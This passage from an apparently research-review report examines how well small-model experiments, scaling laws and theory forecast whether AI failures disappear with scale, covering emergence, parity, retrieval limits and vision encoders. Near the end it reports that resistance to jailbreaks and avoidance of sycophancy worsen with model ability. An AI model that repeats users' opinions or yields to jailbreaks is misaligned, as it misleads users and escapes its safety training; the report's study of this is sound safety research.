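where N is the number of parameters and M the number of training tokens. More parameters shrink the second term and more data shrink the third, but L₀ stays. It isn't the same as an error floor on a task. Even a perfect speller can't know which word comes next, so some loss remains when the misspelling rate is zero.

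*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the usual way to estimate the five constants. A program starts from many combinations of guesses, adjusts each one until it can no longer improve the formula's fit to the measured losses, and keeps the combination that fits best.

Forecasts from smaller models can go wrong, as an invented example shows. Let C be compute as a multiple of the smallest training run's, and suppose a generator's error rate follows one of two curves.

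| C | C^(−0.2) | 0.10 + 0.9 × C^(−0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.606 |
| 100 | 0.398 | 0.385 |
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.260 |
| 1 billion | 0.016 | 0.105 |

Only the second curve has a floor, at 10%. Over the first four sizes the two curves never differ by more than 2.5 percentage points, and at C = 10 and C = 100 the curve with the floor is the lower one. On a test of 1,000 words, the standard error at C = 10 is about 1.5 points, before counting chance differences between training runs. A forecaster therefore can't detect the floor from the small models. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking a fitted curve against small runs kept out of the fit, which is sensible, but both of these curves would probably pass.

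Tests on small models can still settle some cases. Suppose these two curves are the only candidates and the target is 15%. The first curve reaches the target at a C of about 13,000 and the second at about 105,000. A developer who has tested models up to a C of 1,000 and can go up to 200,000 can call the failure scale-bound without knowing which curve is right. For a target of 5%, the first curve needs a C of 3.2 million and the second never reaches the target.

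On synthetic measurements, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that scored within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the range of the training runs, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Real data are just as ambiguous. For four published series of language models, they looked for curves that fitted the data at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. These curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss varied by a factor of 14 in one series and 146 in another. Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit, by 2% to 180% in these four cases. Their algorithm finds the whole range of near-best forecasts, so a developer can see how wide it is.

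The estimated floor also depends on the formula. For the same training runs, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) estimated a floor of 1.042 with a single power law and 0.106 with the sum of two. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving the floor out of the formula changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two for six models from Pythia, a series of open language models.

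An error floor fitted to one set of models applies only to their training recipe. T5's errors in spelling rare words seemed to have reached a floor, but PaLM, which also uses subword tokens, spelled them far better.

### Why a skill can seem to appear suddenly

On some tasks, smaller models show no trend to extrapolate. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic. Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion, so the task alone doesn't determine the threshold.

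The way a test is scored can produce such a jump. Suppose a model gets each letter of a ten-letter word right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole word right with probability p^10.

| Letters right | Words right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that goes from getting 50% of letters right to 70% has made real progress, but its word score barely rises. On a test of 100 words, the model at 50% would most likely score zero. The word score then rises from 35% to 90% as letter accuracy goes from 90% to 99%.

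In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. They tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The skill seemed to appear suddenly when they gave credit only for fully correct answers, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. With many more test questions, even the small models gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

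"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. That figure is harder to interpret without the share of all BIG-Bench tests that use those two measures. Finally, the paper showed that ordinary image-recognition networks can look emergent when they are required to give several correct answers in a row. It claimed that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models can't have them.

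A forecaster who counted correct letters in Parti's signs, rather than correct signs, could have measured progress at the smaller model sizes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises *PassUntil*, a method that applies the same idea to whole answers by measuring success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect.

A smoother measure, such as letter accuracy, doesn't show where errors will stop falling. If letter accuracy levels off at 99% and errors are independent, about 10% of ten-letter words will still be wrong. Nobody can detect that 1% floor in models that still miss 30% of letters. Errors aren't always independent, either. The T5 generator never spelled "exquisite" correctly, so its mistakes on that word were not random.

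### Replies to the mirage argument

Wei and colleagues had already noticed on six BIG-Bench tasks that the loss on correct answers can improve while accuracy stays flat. They pointed out that this didn't let them predict when accuracy would start to rise.

Some jumps in performance remain when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. Accuracy and the average probability given to the correct option both stayed at 25% until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, a squared-error measure that Schaeffer and colleagues favoured, improved earlier, but only because the models became less confident in their guesses. Until loss reached the same threshold, their scores were no better than 0.75, which a model can get by giving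 every option a probability of one quarter.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different kind of counterexample: a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at all with fewer than a certain number of layers. This shows that some tasks have real thresholds, but not how many everyday tasks do.

Chance in training matters as well. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tested ten Pythia models at each size, identical except for their random starting point. Some of the smallest models learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten succeeded. A developer who trains one model per size might see a sudden jump where the share of successful runs rises gradually, or might mistake one unlucky run for a limit of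 the design.

The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains some sudden jumps in performance, but researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and inside models during training. Nobody can yet say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works. A lack of improvement across small models is therefore weak evidence that larger ones will also fail, even on a smooth measure. On MMLU, for example, models did no better than guessing by any of the three measures until the loss fell to 2.2, and then they improved.

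### Predicting skills from the loss

If loss is predictable and skills depend on loss, a forecaster could predict a model's loss and then estimate its skills from that. Du and colleagues tested whether loss predicts skill. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same data, tokenizer and basic design, and gave them 12 tests in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

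On eight tests, performance improved steadily from the start, and its correlation with loss was between −0.96 and −0.99, where −1 is a perfect straight line. On the other four tests (two exams and two sets of mathematics problems), models stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and the correlations were weaker, between −0.83 and −0.90. These correlations measure how closely performance tracked loss within the data, not how accurately loss would forecast the performance of larger models.

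For the eight tests that improved steadily, this method could have supported a forecast over a short distance. For the other four, it would have failed to distinguish a problem that scale could fix from a floor. The researchers trained 28 of their smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and the results on these four tests looked like guessing, with no sign of a threshold at a loss of 2.2. The method is also poorly suited to questions about tokenizers, because changing the tokenizer changes what a loss of 2.2 means.

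The steady pattern is less common than those eight tests suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple curve as loss fell in 18 of them, or 39%. On the other tasks, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to interpret or showed no trend. (Some of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks reversed direction at the largest model size.) The 39% covers only the range already tested, so the share of tasks with correct long-range forecasts could be lower.

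Small changes in the set-up also changed the result. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used more answer options and a somewhat different model design. In the second study, the reading test BoolQ seemed to show no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend appeared with a wider range, but someone who saw only the narrow range could easily have reported a floor. Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better for answering questions in conversation.

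### Using models that already exist

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 public models from 21 families. They looked for a few underlying quantities that could reproduce the models' scores on standard benchmarks. Three quantities accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

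To forecast a new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve that relates the three quantities, S, to the error rate:

error = h / (1 + e^(β·S + c))

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The forecasts had a much lower squared error than forecasts from compute alone, partly because model families differ in how efficiently they use compute. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in advance and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The curves still predicted performance well. On two benchmarks for AI agents, the researchers closely predicted GPT-4's score from clearly weaker models.

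This is an impressive record, but the formula can't represent an error floor, because the error always goes to zero as S grows. The constant h, which the researchers kept between 0.8 and 1, only sets the error rate of the weakest models. If models improved on a task for a while and then got stuck at 10% error, the method would still forecast success. Its tests couldn't expose this weakness, because stronger models had already solved the four emergent tasks.

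The method can forecast that a failure will fade as models improve in general, but it can't show that scaling up the old recipe would have fixed it. Newer families have better data and designs as well as more compute, and S rises with all three. Ruan and colleagues can, however, convert a model's abilities into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match them. This scale equivalent makes the effect of a different recipe easy to express, at least where the linear fits hold.

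### Fine-tuning small models to bring a skill forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the hardest case, in which every existing model is still guessing. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the skill appear at a weaker stage of general training. More examples bring it forward further. They described the loss at which the skill first appears, λ, as a function of the number of examples, n:

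λ(n) = k × (log n)^γ + c

Researchers measured the loss at which models start to succeed after fine-tuning on different numbers of examples, then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should start to succeed.

The researchers ran the test on snapshots from the training of OpenLLaMA, an open model series. They fitted the curve to the 3-billion-parameter version, which was at or near chance on all four tasks, and checked the forecast against the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then tested how far ahead the method could forecast. It worked for models with up to 4.3 times the training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 times on judging grammar and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. For skills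 that small models already show to some degree, OpenAI had made forecasts for models with 1,000 times the compute.

An error of 0.1 in the predicted loss can mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for difficult programming problems, of which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the skill would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they translated into 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. If a drop of 0.15 takes 4.6 times as many parameters, an error of 0.1 changes the predicted parameter count by a factor of almost three. Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta didn't train a larger model on the same data.

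Of the methods here, fine-tuning small models comes closest to distinguishing a floor from a skill that hasn't appeared yet. If a small model can do the task after training on a few hundred examples, its design clearly doesn't rule the task out. With enough scale, the untuned model should reach the predicted λ if λ is well above L₀, the lowest loss the design can reach, but it never will if λ is below L₀. This comparison needs a good estimate of L₀, which is hard to get from small models. If a model still fails after fine-tuning, that is weak evidence either way, since it may have a floor or may just be too small.

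Larger models had already learned the four tasks, so Snell and colleagues could not measure how often their method predicts a skill that never appears.

### Forecasts for skills that cannot appear

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did test for such false alarms, on a very small scale. The skill was copying a pattern: after seeing "A B" in a text, the model should predict B the next time A appears. In transformers, an attention component that looks at the previous token usually forms before this skill does, so Howe used that component as an early warning.

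Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that could learn the skill and 15 networks that couldn't. In this report's terms, ten of the 15 failures were data-bound, because the training text had no repetition to learn the skill from, and five were architecture-bound, because a single layer is too few. In the 30 successful networks, the warning came about 975 steps, or 15% of the training run, before the skill appeared. There were no false alarms in the other 15.

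Howe then designed a second artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful on its own. The warning sign now appeared in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required some early improvement in copying.

One independent researcher did this work on tiny networks, for a skill whose inner workings were already well understood. It also forecasts when a skill appears within a training run, not the model size at which it appears. Still, the second language is a good reason for caution about Parti, since a model can get better at drawing letter shapes because they make pictures look realistic, whether or not it will ever learn to spell.

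### Choosing between two designs

A developer often needs to know only which of two designs will scale better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that very small language models can help answer this if tuned much more carefully than usual. Tuning means trying different training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The researchers fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves' predictions at 268 million. They saw no usable curve when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. A usable curve appeared with 64 combinations, and it was accurate with 256.

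Small models need careful tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, a developer has a 28% chance of finding a good setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Light tuning therefore tends to make small models look worse than they are, which makes the fitted curve too steep and exaggerates the benefit of scale.

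Even with careful tuning, estimates of the floor, L₀, varied widely when Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs, although the curves agreed near the data. They concluded that such estimates aren't reliable until the curve has visibly begun to flatten.

They then tried the approach on the question of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which had taken the field almost three years to settle. These layers keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The original design put them after each main block (post-norm), while most later models put them before it (pre-norm). The researchers trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, trying at least 128 settings each time. This took about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters.

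Pre-norm was easier to tune and reached lower losses over the range tested, which agrees with what the field had decided by 2020. But the long-range forecast depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same loss floor, L₀. Pre-norm stayed ahead if they did, but if each design had its own L₀, post-norm eventually overtook it in the fitted curves, at sizes larger than any trained.

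A comparison of text encoders with and without letter input would have the same limit. It could show how much extra scale would make up for the lack of letter input near the sizes tested, but not whether the subword design's error rate would level off at a higher value as scale increases.

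## 2020 to 2026: forecasting from proofs and from tests of single components

Curves fitted to small models rarely reveal an error floor before performance gets close to it. A mathematical proof could reveal one earlier, because it can cover every setting of a network's parameters, including ones that nobody has trained. Testing a single component can also reveal a floor, and it costs much less than training a series of models.

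### Parity in a single pass

The best-studied example is parity, or whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person can solve it by flipping a switch at each 1. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, learn this easily. A transformer processes the whole string at once, in a fixed number of layers.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved two limits on transformers that answer in one pass. The first assumes hard attention, where each attention unit attends only to the position with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the symbols in the right way can draw every unit's attention to them, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the other symbols, however long the string is. In a long enough string, some symbols therefore have no effect on the answer. Such a transformer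 must get the parity of some strings of 0s and 1s wrong, because flipping any symbol changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over all positions. Hahn proved that changing one of n symbols in such a transformer's input moves the output by at most K/n, where K depends on the parameters. If K = 10, one symbol can move the output by at most 1 in a string of ten symbols, but by at most 0.001 in a string of 10,000. On the longer string, the network may still give the right answer, but with a probability barely above one half.

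Neither result rules out computing parity with real transformers. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer with soft attention that computes parity at any length. The first layer averages the symbols to find the number of ones, k, and marks position k. The second layer checks whether that position is odd or even. The network made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Its confidence shrank with length, as Hahn had proved, but layer normalization in its original form, which the proof does not cover, restores the confidence.

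Ordinary training doesn't find this solution. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the difficulty to sensitivity, the average number of single-symbol flips that change the answer. For parity, this number equals the string's length, n, compared with only about √n for deciding whether ones are in the majority. They proved that when sensitivity grows as fast as length, tiny random changes to a transformer's parameters substantially change its answers on long strings. The solutions are therefore isolated points that training is unlikely to reach. The original claim that transformers can't compute parity had become a claim that they can't easily learn it.

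These theorems concern long strings, so they don't explain failures on short ones. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found that GPT-5.2 got the parity of 11000 wrong when told to give only the answer. There are only 32 binary strings of length five, and a large transformer could memorise the parity of each, so this mistake needs another explanation.

### Writing out the steps

A model can avoid the problem by writing, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, like keeping a running count of letters in "strawberry". For 11000 it would write odd, even, even, even, even. The network runs again for each step, so a theorem about a single pass does not apply.

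In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers with and without written steps. The models without written steps did no better than guessing on strings at least five symbols longer than those in training. When the training data included written steps and labels marking each position, every model trained on strings of up to 40 symbols scored perfectly on strings of 50.

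In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that under hard attention, the number of reasoning steps needed to compute parity must grow in proportion to the length of the string. In their experiments, ordinary trained transformers succeeded on strings of up to 500 symbols when they wrote down the running parity at least about once every three symbols. Writing meaningless dots instead helped much less, so the content of the steps matters as well as the extra computation.

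A proof holds only for the set-up it assumes. Anyone who used Hahn's theorem in 2020 to predict that chatbots would never handle parity would have been wrong, even though developers kept the transformer architecture. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't guarantee a correct answer, however. Sato found that even the reasoning model GPT-5.2-Thinking often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced.

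### Search with one vector per document

Some theorems do describe systems that people use. Many search engines represent each document and each query as a single vector, and return the documents whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's. In August 2025 Orion Weller and colleagues showed that the number of dimensions limits which groups of documents such a system can return. With one dimension, each document is a point on a line, and the top results are always those with the largest or the smallest values. Four documents form six pairs, but only two of those pairs can be the top two results. Training the encoder better can't remove this limit while the system keeps one vector per document with the same number of dimensions.

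To test real systems, Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short documents describing what people like, with queries such as "Who likes apples?" Each query had two correct documents, and the 1,000 queries covered nearly all pairs of 46 of the documents. The best single-vector models found fewer than a fifth of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while a decades-old keyword method found the great majority.

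The models failed long before they reached the proven limit, so the theorem does not explain their failure. In theory, four dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair from a collection of any size. If document number t is placed at the point (t, t², t³, t⁴), then for any two documents a and b, there is a query that ranks documents by −(t − a)²(t − b)². This score is zero for a and b and negative for all others, so a and b rank first. More generally, a classical result in geometry shows that retrieving any group of k documents from a large collection takes 2k dimensions.

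The models in the test had up to 4,096 dimensions, so their failure resembles the parity case, since suitable vectors exist but training didn't produce them. Weller and colleagues also optimised vectors directly, without any language model, and extrapolated that 4,096 dimensions would cover all pairs among about 250 million documents. That figure estimates what optimisation can find and isn't a proven limit, but such an estimate is often more useful to a search company than the theorem.

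### Five limits that scale supposedly can't remove

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that five failures of language models will persist as the models scale. They offer the most formal proofs for hallucination (fluent but false output).

To prove their first theorem, they list all models and all possible inputs, then define the "truth" so that the first model is wrong about the first input, the second about the second, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The logic is sound, but this truth is defined only to contradict the models and has no connection to subjects such as medicine or history. A model that makes one error among infinitely many inputs can also meet any target error rate above zero. And because the argument covers every computer program, it can't help anyone choose between designs.

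A second theorem extends this to infinitely many errors per model. On input k, the printed proof contradicts model number k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it still contradicts each model only once. This is easy to fix by going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, but infinitely many errors can still be a vanishing share of all answers. A third theorem uses Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will stop (the halting problem). It requires the model to answer yes or no, but a deployed chatbot can say it doesn't know.

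Their result about arbitrary facts is more practical. If facts follow no pattern, as with many dates, a model has to learn each one separately, so the number of training examples has to grow with the number of facts. The rare Chinese characters that Qwen-Image couldn't draw were a similar case. But this is a reason to add data rather than a barrier to scaling. The result also assumes that the model answers from memory, while many deployed systems can look facts up.

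The other four claims rest mostly on how developers currently train and use models.

| Failure | Cause that Mohsin and colleagues give | Does it hold for deployed systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of long texts | Too little training on late positions; attention spread thin | The first part depends on the training data |
| Weak reasoning | Training rewards likely text, not valid inference | Only partly, since reasoning models also get rewards for correct answers |
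| Unreliable retrieval | Limited room for documents; noisy ranking | Yes, though a system can search more than once |
| Misread images | Language dominates joint training | Depends on the training recipe |

Mohsin and colleagues also propose remedies, such as better training on positions and different forms of attention, so most of these limits seem to be objective-bound, data-bound or architecture-bound failures, which developers can fix.

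### A theory that makes testable predictions

Zhou and colleagues proposed a more useful kind of theory about length generalization, the ability to solve longer problems than those in training. They used RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can easily learn. RASP-L has no loops and allows almost no arithmetic on positions.

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program exists for the task, and the training data is varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fail on longer inputs. Transformers generalized on all four tasks that met these conditions: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. They failed to generalize on parity,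 addition and copying with repeats, for which the researchers had no short RASP-L program.

The conjecture also helped them repair failures. Addition has a short program when sums are written from the last digit to the first, with labels to match up the digits. Most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits in this format then handled 50-digit sums perfectly, even with the longest possible chain of carries. Addition in the normal order has a longer program, and models learned it once the training data contained enough long carries. For finding the most frequent symbol, adding written steps that look natural to people but have no short program made the models worse.

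Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the idea into a precise theory based on a related language, C-RASP. They tested it on 17 simple formal languages, training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalized to longer strings only on the 13. Results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the theory.

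These were small transformers trained from scratch. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested the predictions on pretrained language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, where they held up less well. The models copied strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly even when symbols repeated, which should have been hard. Finding what follows the first occurrence of a repeated symbol should have been easier, but they did it poorly. They were also better at finding the symbol after a given one than the symbol before it, although the theory treats the two tasks alike. This is probably because they were trained to predict what comes next in ordinary text.

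The theory did better on fundamental limits. Fine-tuning removed the left-right difference on tasks where the theory guarantees generalization. When models copied nonsense paragraphs of about 500 tokens, their errors mostly began at tokens that were followed by different tokens in different places in the passage. This is consistent with the theory, in which repetition makes copying difficult.

C-RASP is the most predictive account of length generalization available, according to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026). But no general method can calculate how long the training examples must be before a model generalizes. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantees also assume an idealized form of learning. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that a short program may not make a task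 easy to learn, because a large, randomly initialized transformer mixes many computations together.

For tasks without a RASP-L program, changing the architecture can help. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that transformers that reuse their layers more times on longer problems generalize better than a standard approach. Forecasters can therefore use the theory to separate some failures caused by the architecture from failures that better data would fix. But the theory only applies to tasks with an exact algorithm, and nobody can write a RASP-L program for generating an image of a shop sign.

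### Testing one component at a time

For most failures, forecasters have to rely on experiments. The earlier tests of image generators suggest a procedure with four steps.

1. Measure the ceiling. Give the component ideal input and see what survives, as in the round trip through an autoencoder. If the result misses the target error rate, enlarging the rest of the system won't help. This is a true ceiling only if no stronger decoder could recover more.
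2. Swap the part, keep everything else fixed and retrain, as Liu and colleagues did with text encoders in 2022. Repeating the swap at several model sizes shows whether the advantage shrinks with scale.
3. Supply the missing information directly, as GlyphControl did with its drawing of the requested words. Errors that remain after such help must arise later in the system.
4. Probe for the information. Train a small classifier to recover it from the component's output, and test it on examples unrelated to the training ones, as Itzhak and Levy did with spellings.

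Steps 1 and 4 come first in practice because they don't require retraining the generator. The steps are more informative together than alone. If a probe finds the information and supplying it directly still reduces errors, the system has the information but doesn't use it well, so more scale or training could plausibly help. A failed probe alone is weak evidence that the information is missing, since the probe may be too simple.

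### Image pairs that CLIP can't tell apart

In January 2024 Shengbang Tong and colleagues used component tests to find out why chatbots misread pictures. Many chatbots receive images through CLIP's image encoder. The researchers looked for pairs of different pictures to which CLIP gives nearly the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. They kept the pairs that DINOv2, a network trained only on images, represents quite differently.

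They wrote questions about 150 of these pairs, asking, for example, which way an animal is facing, and marked a pair correct only if a model answered correctly for both pictures. People got 96% of the pairs right. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, got 39%, and the open model LLaVA-1.5 got 25%, no better than guessing.

Tong and colleagues sorted the difficulties into nine patterns and tested a range of CLIP models on each. Larger networks and more training data clearly helped with only two: colour and appearance, and the state or condition of an object. The other seven remained difficult: direction, the presence of a particular feature, counts, relative position, physical structure, viewpoint and written text. This suggested that scaling CLIP wouldn't fix those seven, though each pattern had only 15 image-caption pairs and the models differed in more than size.

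The researchers then added DINOv2's features to LLaVA-1.5, which raised its score only from 24.7% to 28.0%. If the encoder had been the only problem, better features should have helped more, though DINOv2 may also lack some of the needed information.

Later in 2024 Siting Li, Pang Wei Koh and Simon Du showed that nearly identical CLIP vectors can still contain the answer. They used photographs in which an object is either to the left or to the right of another. The CLIP vectors for each pair had an average similarity above 0.99, and CLIP matched captions to the pictures no better than chance. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same image encoder, yet it was right almost every time. (It also receives separate vectors for patches of the picture, while CLIP's own matching uses one summary vector.)

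A similarity of 0.99 still leaves an angle of about 8 degrees between two vectors, and a trained network can learn to use a small, consistent difference. On Tong's pairs, LLaVA-1.5 improved when it received both pictures together, or when the researchers made it give the image more weight, so part of the failure was in how the language model used CLIP's output. High similarity mostly measured how hard the information was to use, although it had looked like a limit on what the model could do.

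### What image generators take from the text encoder

In June 2026, Spingarn and colleagues asked the reverse question of how much of a text encoder's output an image generator uses. Besides the averaged vectors described earlier, which keep each word's meaning and position, they tried versions that removed the position or even the link between the pieces of a split word. An AI judge compared pictures made from each version with those made from the full vectors. The versions without positions did noticeably worse. Pictures from the averaged vectors were no worse in at least 65% of comparisons for most models and prompt sets, while pictures from the full vectors were no worse in 70% to 90%.

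The table shows how the result varied. The first four columns of scores are from GenEval, and the last gives the share of pictures judged no worse on DrawBench prompts for images containing text.

| Generator | Overall, full vectors | Overall, meaning and position only | Two objects, full | Two objects, meaning and position only | Text prompts, no worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 66.0 | 63.9 | 82.6 | 77.5 | 27% |
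| FLUX.1 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 90.4 | 88.8 | 37% |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | 71.3 | 92.7 | 58.9 | 24% |

For the first two generators, this weakens any diagnosis that attributes mixed-up colours or positions to the encoder. The image network evidently works out most of the sentence structure by itself, so a richer description from the encoder may not help unless the network learns to use it. But FLUX.2, which uses a language model as its encoder, did considerably worse without the context, so newer generators may rely on context more.

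The experiment provides much less evidence about spelling. Spingarn and colleagues left out DrawBench's misspelled and rare words, where a character-blind encoder should do the most damage, because the generators often failed on them even with the full vectors. The remaining text prompts still had some of the worst results of any category. Spingarn and colleagues attribute this to quotation marks, which change a word's vector. Averaging over ordinary sentences removes that change, and presumably also the signal to write the word "cat" instead of drawing a cat.

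The result also may not apply to the generators people were arguing about in 2022. Imagen and the early Stable Diffusion models used a U-Net, a convolutional image network, while all three generators in the table use transformers. When given only meaning and position, SD-XL produced pictures that were no worse in just 4% of comparisons, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 did so in 0.2%. To check whether the image network was responsible, the researchers trained a small U-Net and a small transformer on simple coloured shapes, using the same frozen T5-XXL encoder. The transformer's pictures were no worse 68% of the time, and the U-Net's 26%.

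A U-Net may need context from the encoder, or it may just work poorly with vectors unlike those it was trained on, as SD-XL did with the vectors from Glyph-ByT5. Retraining each generator on the averaged vectors would distinguish between the two explanations. To test spelling, researchers would also have to take the averages from sentences that put the word in quotation marks, and count wrong letters separately for common and rare words.

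## 2021 to 2026: which safety failures shrink as models improve

A wrong forecast about scale does more harm when the failure is a dangerous answer than when it is a misspelled sign. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) asked how to tell whether a capability lies beyond the "scale ceiling", meaning no amount of scaling would produce it. They also asked how far scaling will resolve hallucination and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and how to tell whether a problem that grows with model size will later shrink. Several theorists had argued that scale would fix neither hallucination nor jailbreaks, but Anwar and colleagues left the question open.

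### Correlating safety with general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general way to determine which safety failures shrink as models improve. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model:

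ability of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ × (score of model i on test j)

This single number captured 71% of the variation in the scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto started their forecasts similarly. For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues computed the rank correlation between ability and safety, which is 100% if the two scores rank the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are opposite. They also computed the correlation between training compute and safety for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

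Ren and colleagues argued that if a safety property rises with ability, it will probably improve in more capable models even if current ones struggle, so safety researchers may do better to work on something else. They treated any correlation below 40% as low; pairs of ordinary ability tests correlated at 67.5% on average. The table gives some of their results for chat models, in percent. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

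| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with ability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82 | 82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81 | 83 |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79 | 80 |
| Sentences written to fool earlier models (ANLI) | 82 | 86 |
| Equal treatment in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33 | 34 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three sets) | −43 to −28 | −23 to −9 |
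| Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −50 | −32 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −67 | −67 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology | −88 | −91 |

The choice of measure can change the forecast completely. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20%. If a(c) is the model's accuracy when its confidence is c, then

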